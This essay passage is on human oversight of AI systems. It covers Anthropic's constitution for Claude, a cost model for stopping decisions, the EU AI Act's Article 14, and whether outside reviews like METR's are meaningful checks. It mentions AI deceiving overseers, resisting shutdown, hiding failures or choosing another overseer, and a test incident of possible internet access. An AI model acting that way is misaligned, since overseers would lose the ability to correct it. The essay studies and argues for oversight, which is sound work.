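An alignment claim can draw support from the fact that people can still correct the system's mistakes. In the constitution for Claude published in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave and why, Anthropic accepts that its training is imperfect. A version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and fix this. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight, for instance by deceiving the people responsible for it or resisting shutdown, even when Claude is confident that it knows better. Claude may still argue, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong. Part of Anthropic's reasoning is that even if Claude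 is right and has excellent grounds, people can't see those grounds, and they need an AI system they can trust on the evidence they do have.

A small calculation shows how little human accuracy this argument requires. Suppose people and an AI system disagree about whether it should go ahead with something. If the people wrongly stop it, the cost is a delay, which counts as 1. If it wrongly goes ahead, the damage is permanent and counts as 100. Let *q* be the chance that the AI system is the one that is wrong. Stopping is the better policy when:

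100 × *q* > 1 × (1 − *q*)

This holds whenever *q* is above about 1%, so letting people stop the system would be worth it even if they were wrong in 98 disagreements out of 100.

The result assumes that stopping does little harm, which is often true of a research project and often false of a system that is running a hospital. It also assumes that mistakes can be corrected later, which requires someone to notice them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, told Transformer that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more cautious, because today's models aren't really superhuman and the field is still working "on easy mode". If later systems can hide their failures, people may still have the formal power to correct them but never see a reason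 to use it.

Another reason for human control is that somebody should be answerable. Anthropic bases its authority over Claude on current laws and norms, which it says make it responsible for the model, and not on any special wisdom. It adds that a model that chose a different overseer, or none, would be dangerous for that reason alone. Outsiders can question, sue or regulate a company, but they have no equivalent way to hold a model to account.

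Having to answer to someone can also expose errors that the people in charge have missed. Anthropic first used an AI agent, to save time, to search about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. While collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic itself discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained the January incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

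Finally, the people an AI system affects have a claim to some say in what it does. Most democracies let citizens vote without testing whether they understand economics, and few people would give up the vote to a committee that made slightly better decisions. In the constitution it wrote for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of helping anyone seize power illegitimately, and treats fair process, accountability and openness as signs of legitimacy. That is a good standard, but most of the people Claude will affect had no part in writing the constitution.

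### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act combines reliability and authority. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, and its aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after other precautions. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do several things:

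- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar.

The first three abilities are about judging well, and overseers in experiments have often failed at them even with time and tools. The last two are powers to act. For example, a recruiter who can't explain what is wrong with a ranking can still set it aside and interview the candidate at the bottom.

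For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. As with a jury, the second person adds nothing if both people make the same mistakes.

Article 14 gives the people affected little say. The overseer usually works for the organization using the system, and a rejected applicant has to rely on other laws to challenge the decision.

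### Is a weak check worse than none?

Critics of human oversight object that a check that seldom catches errors can do harm by making everyone feel safe. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) applies a version of this objection to Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access inside the company. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Gyges therefore considers it worse than misleading to present the arrangement as real oversight, because doing so looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

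Whether false comfort outweighs the benefit depends on how much the check catches. Suppose overseers catch a share *d* of errors, and that developers who know about the check become careless and make *k* times as many. The check does more harm than good if:

*k* × (1 − *d*) > 1

People in the Python study fixed about 39% of silent defects. At that rate, developers would have to make about 65% more errors before the check became harmful. If overseers caught only 5%, about 6% more errors would be enough to make it harmful. The objection is therefore strongest against checks that catch almost nothing, which could include oversight of hidden goals.

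Developers can reduce the danger by measuring *d*, for instance by planting faults, and publishing it with any statement that people have reviewed the work. They can also distinguish the claim that someone has found a system safe from the claim that someone can stop it. A stop button is still useful when its owner is a poor judge, as long as nobody cites the button as evidence that the system is safe.

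That defense works only if the authority is real. Anthropic could veto METR's October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a regulator wouldn't need the company's permission to publish. METR also based the review on Anthropic's internal report alone and called it relatively lightweight. Gyges is right that such an arrangement can't force Anthropic to do anything, but it did let the public know that a reviewer who accepted Anthropic's conclusion thought the argument was inadequate.

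Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the sandwiching experiments, wants such reviews to depend less on the reviewer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

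Readers can find it difficult in practice to check an evaluator's judgment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a great deal of private information, much of it open to more than one interpretation. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers have to trust its interpretation of the missing evidence.
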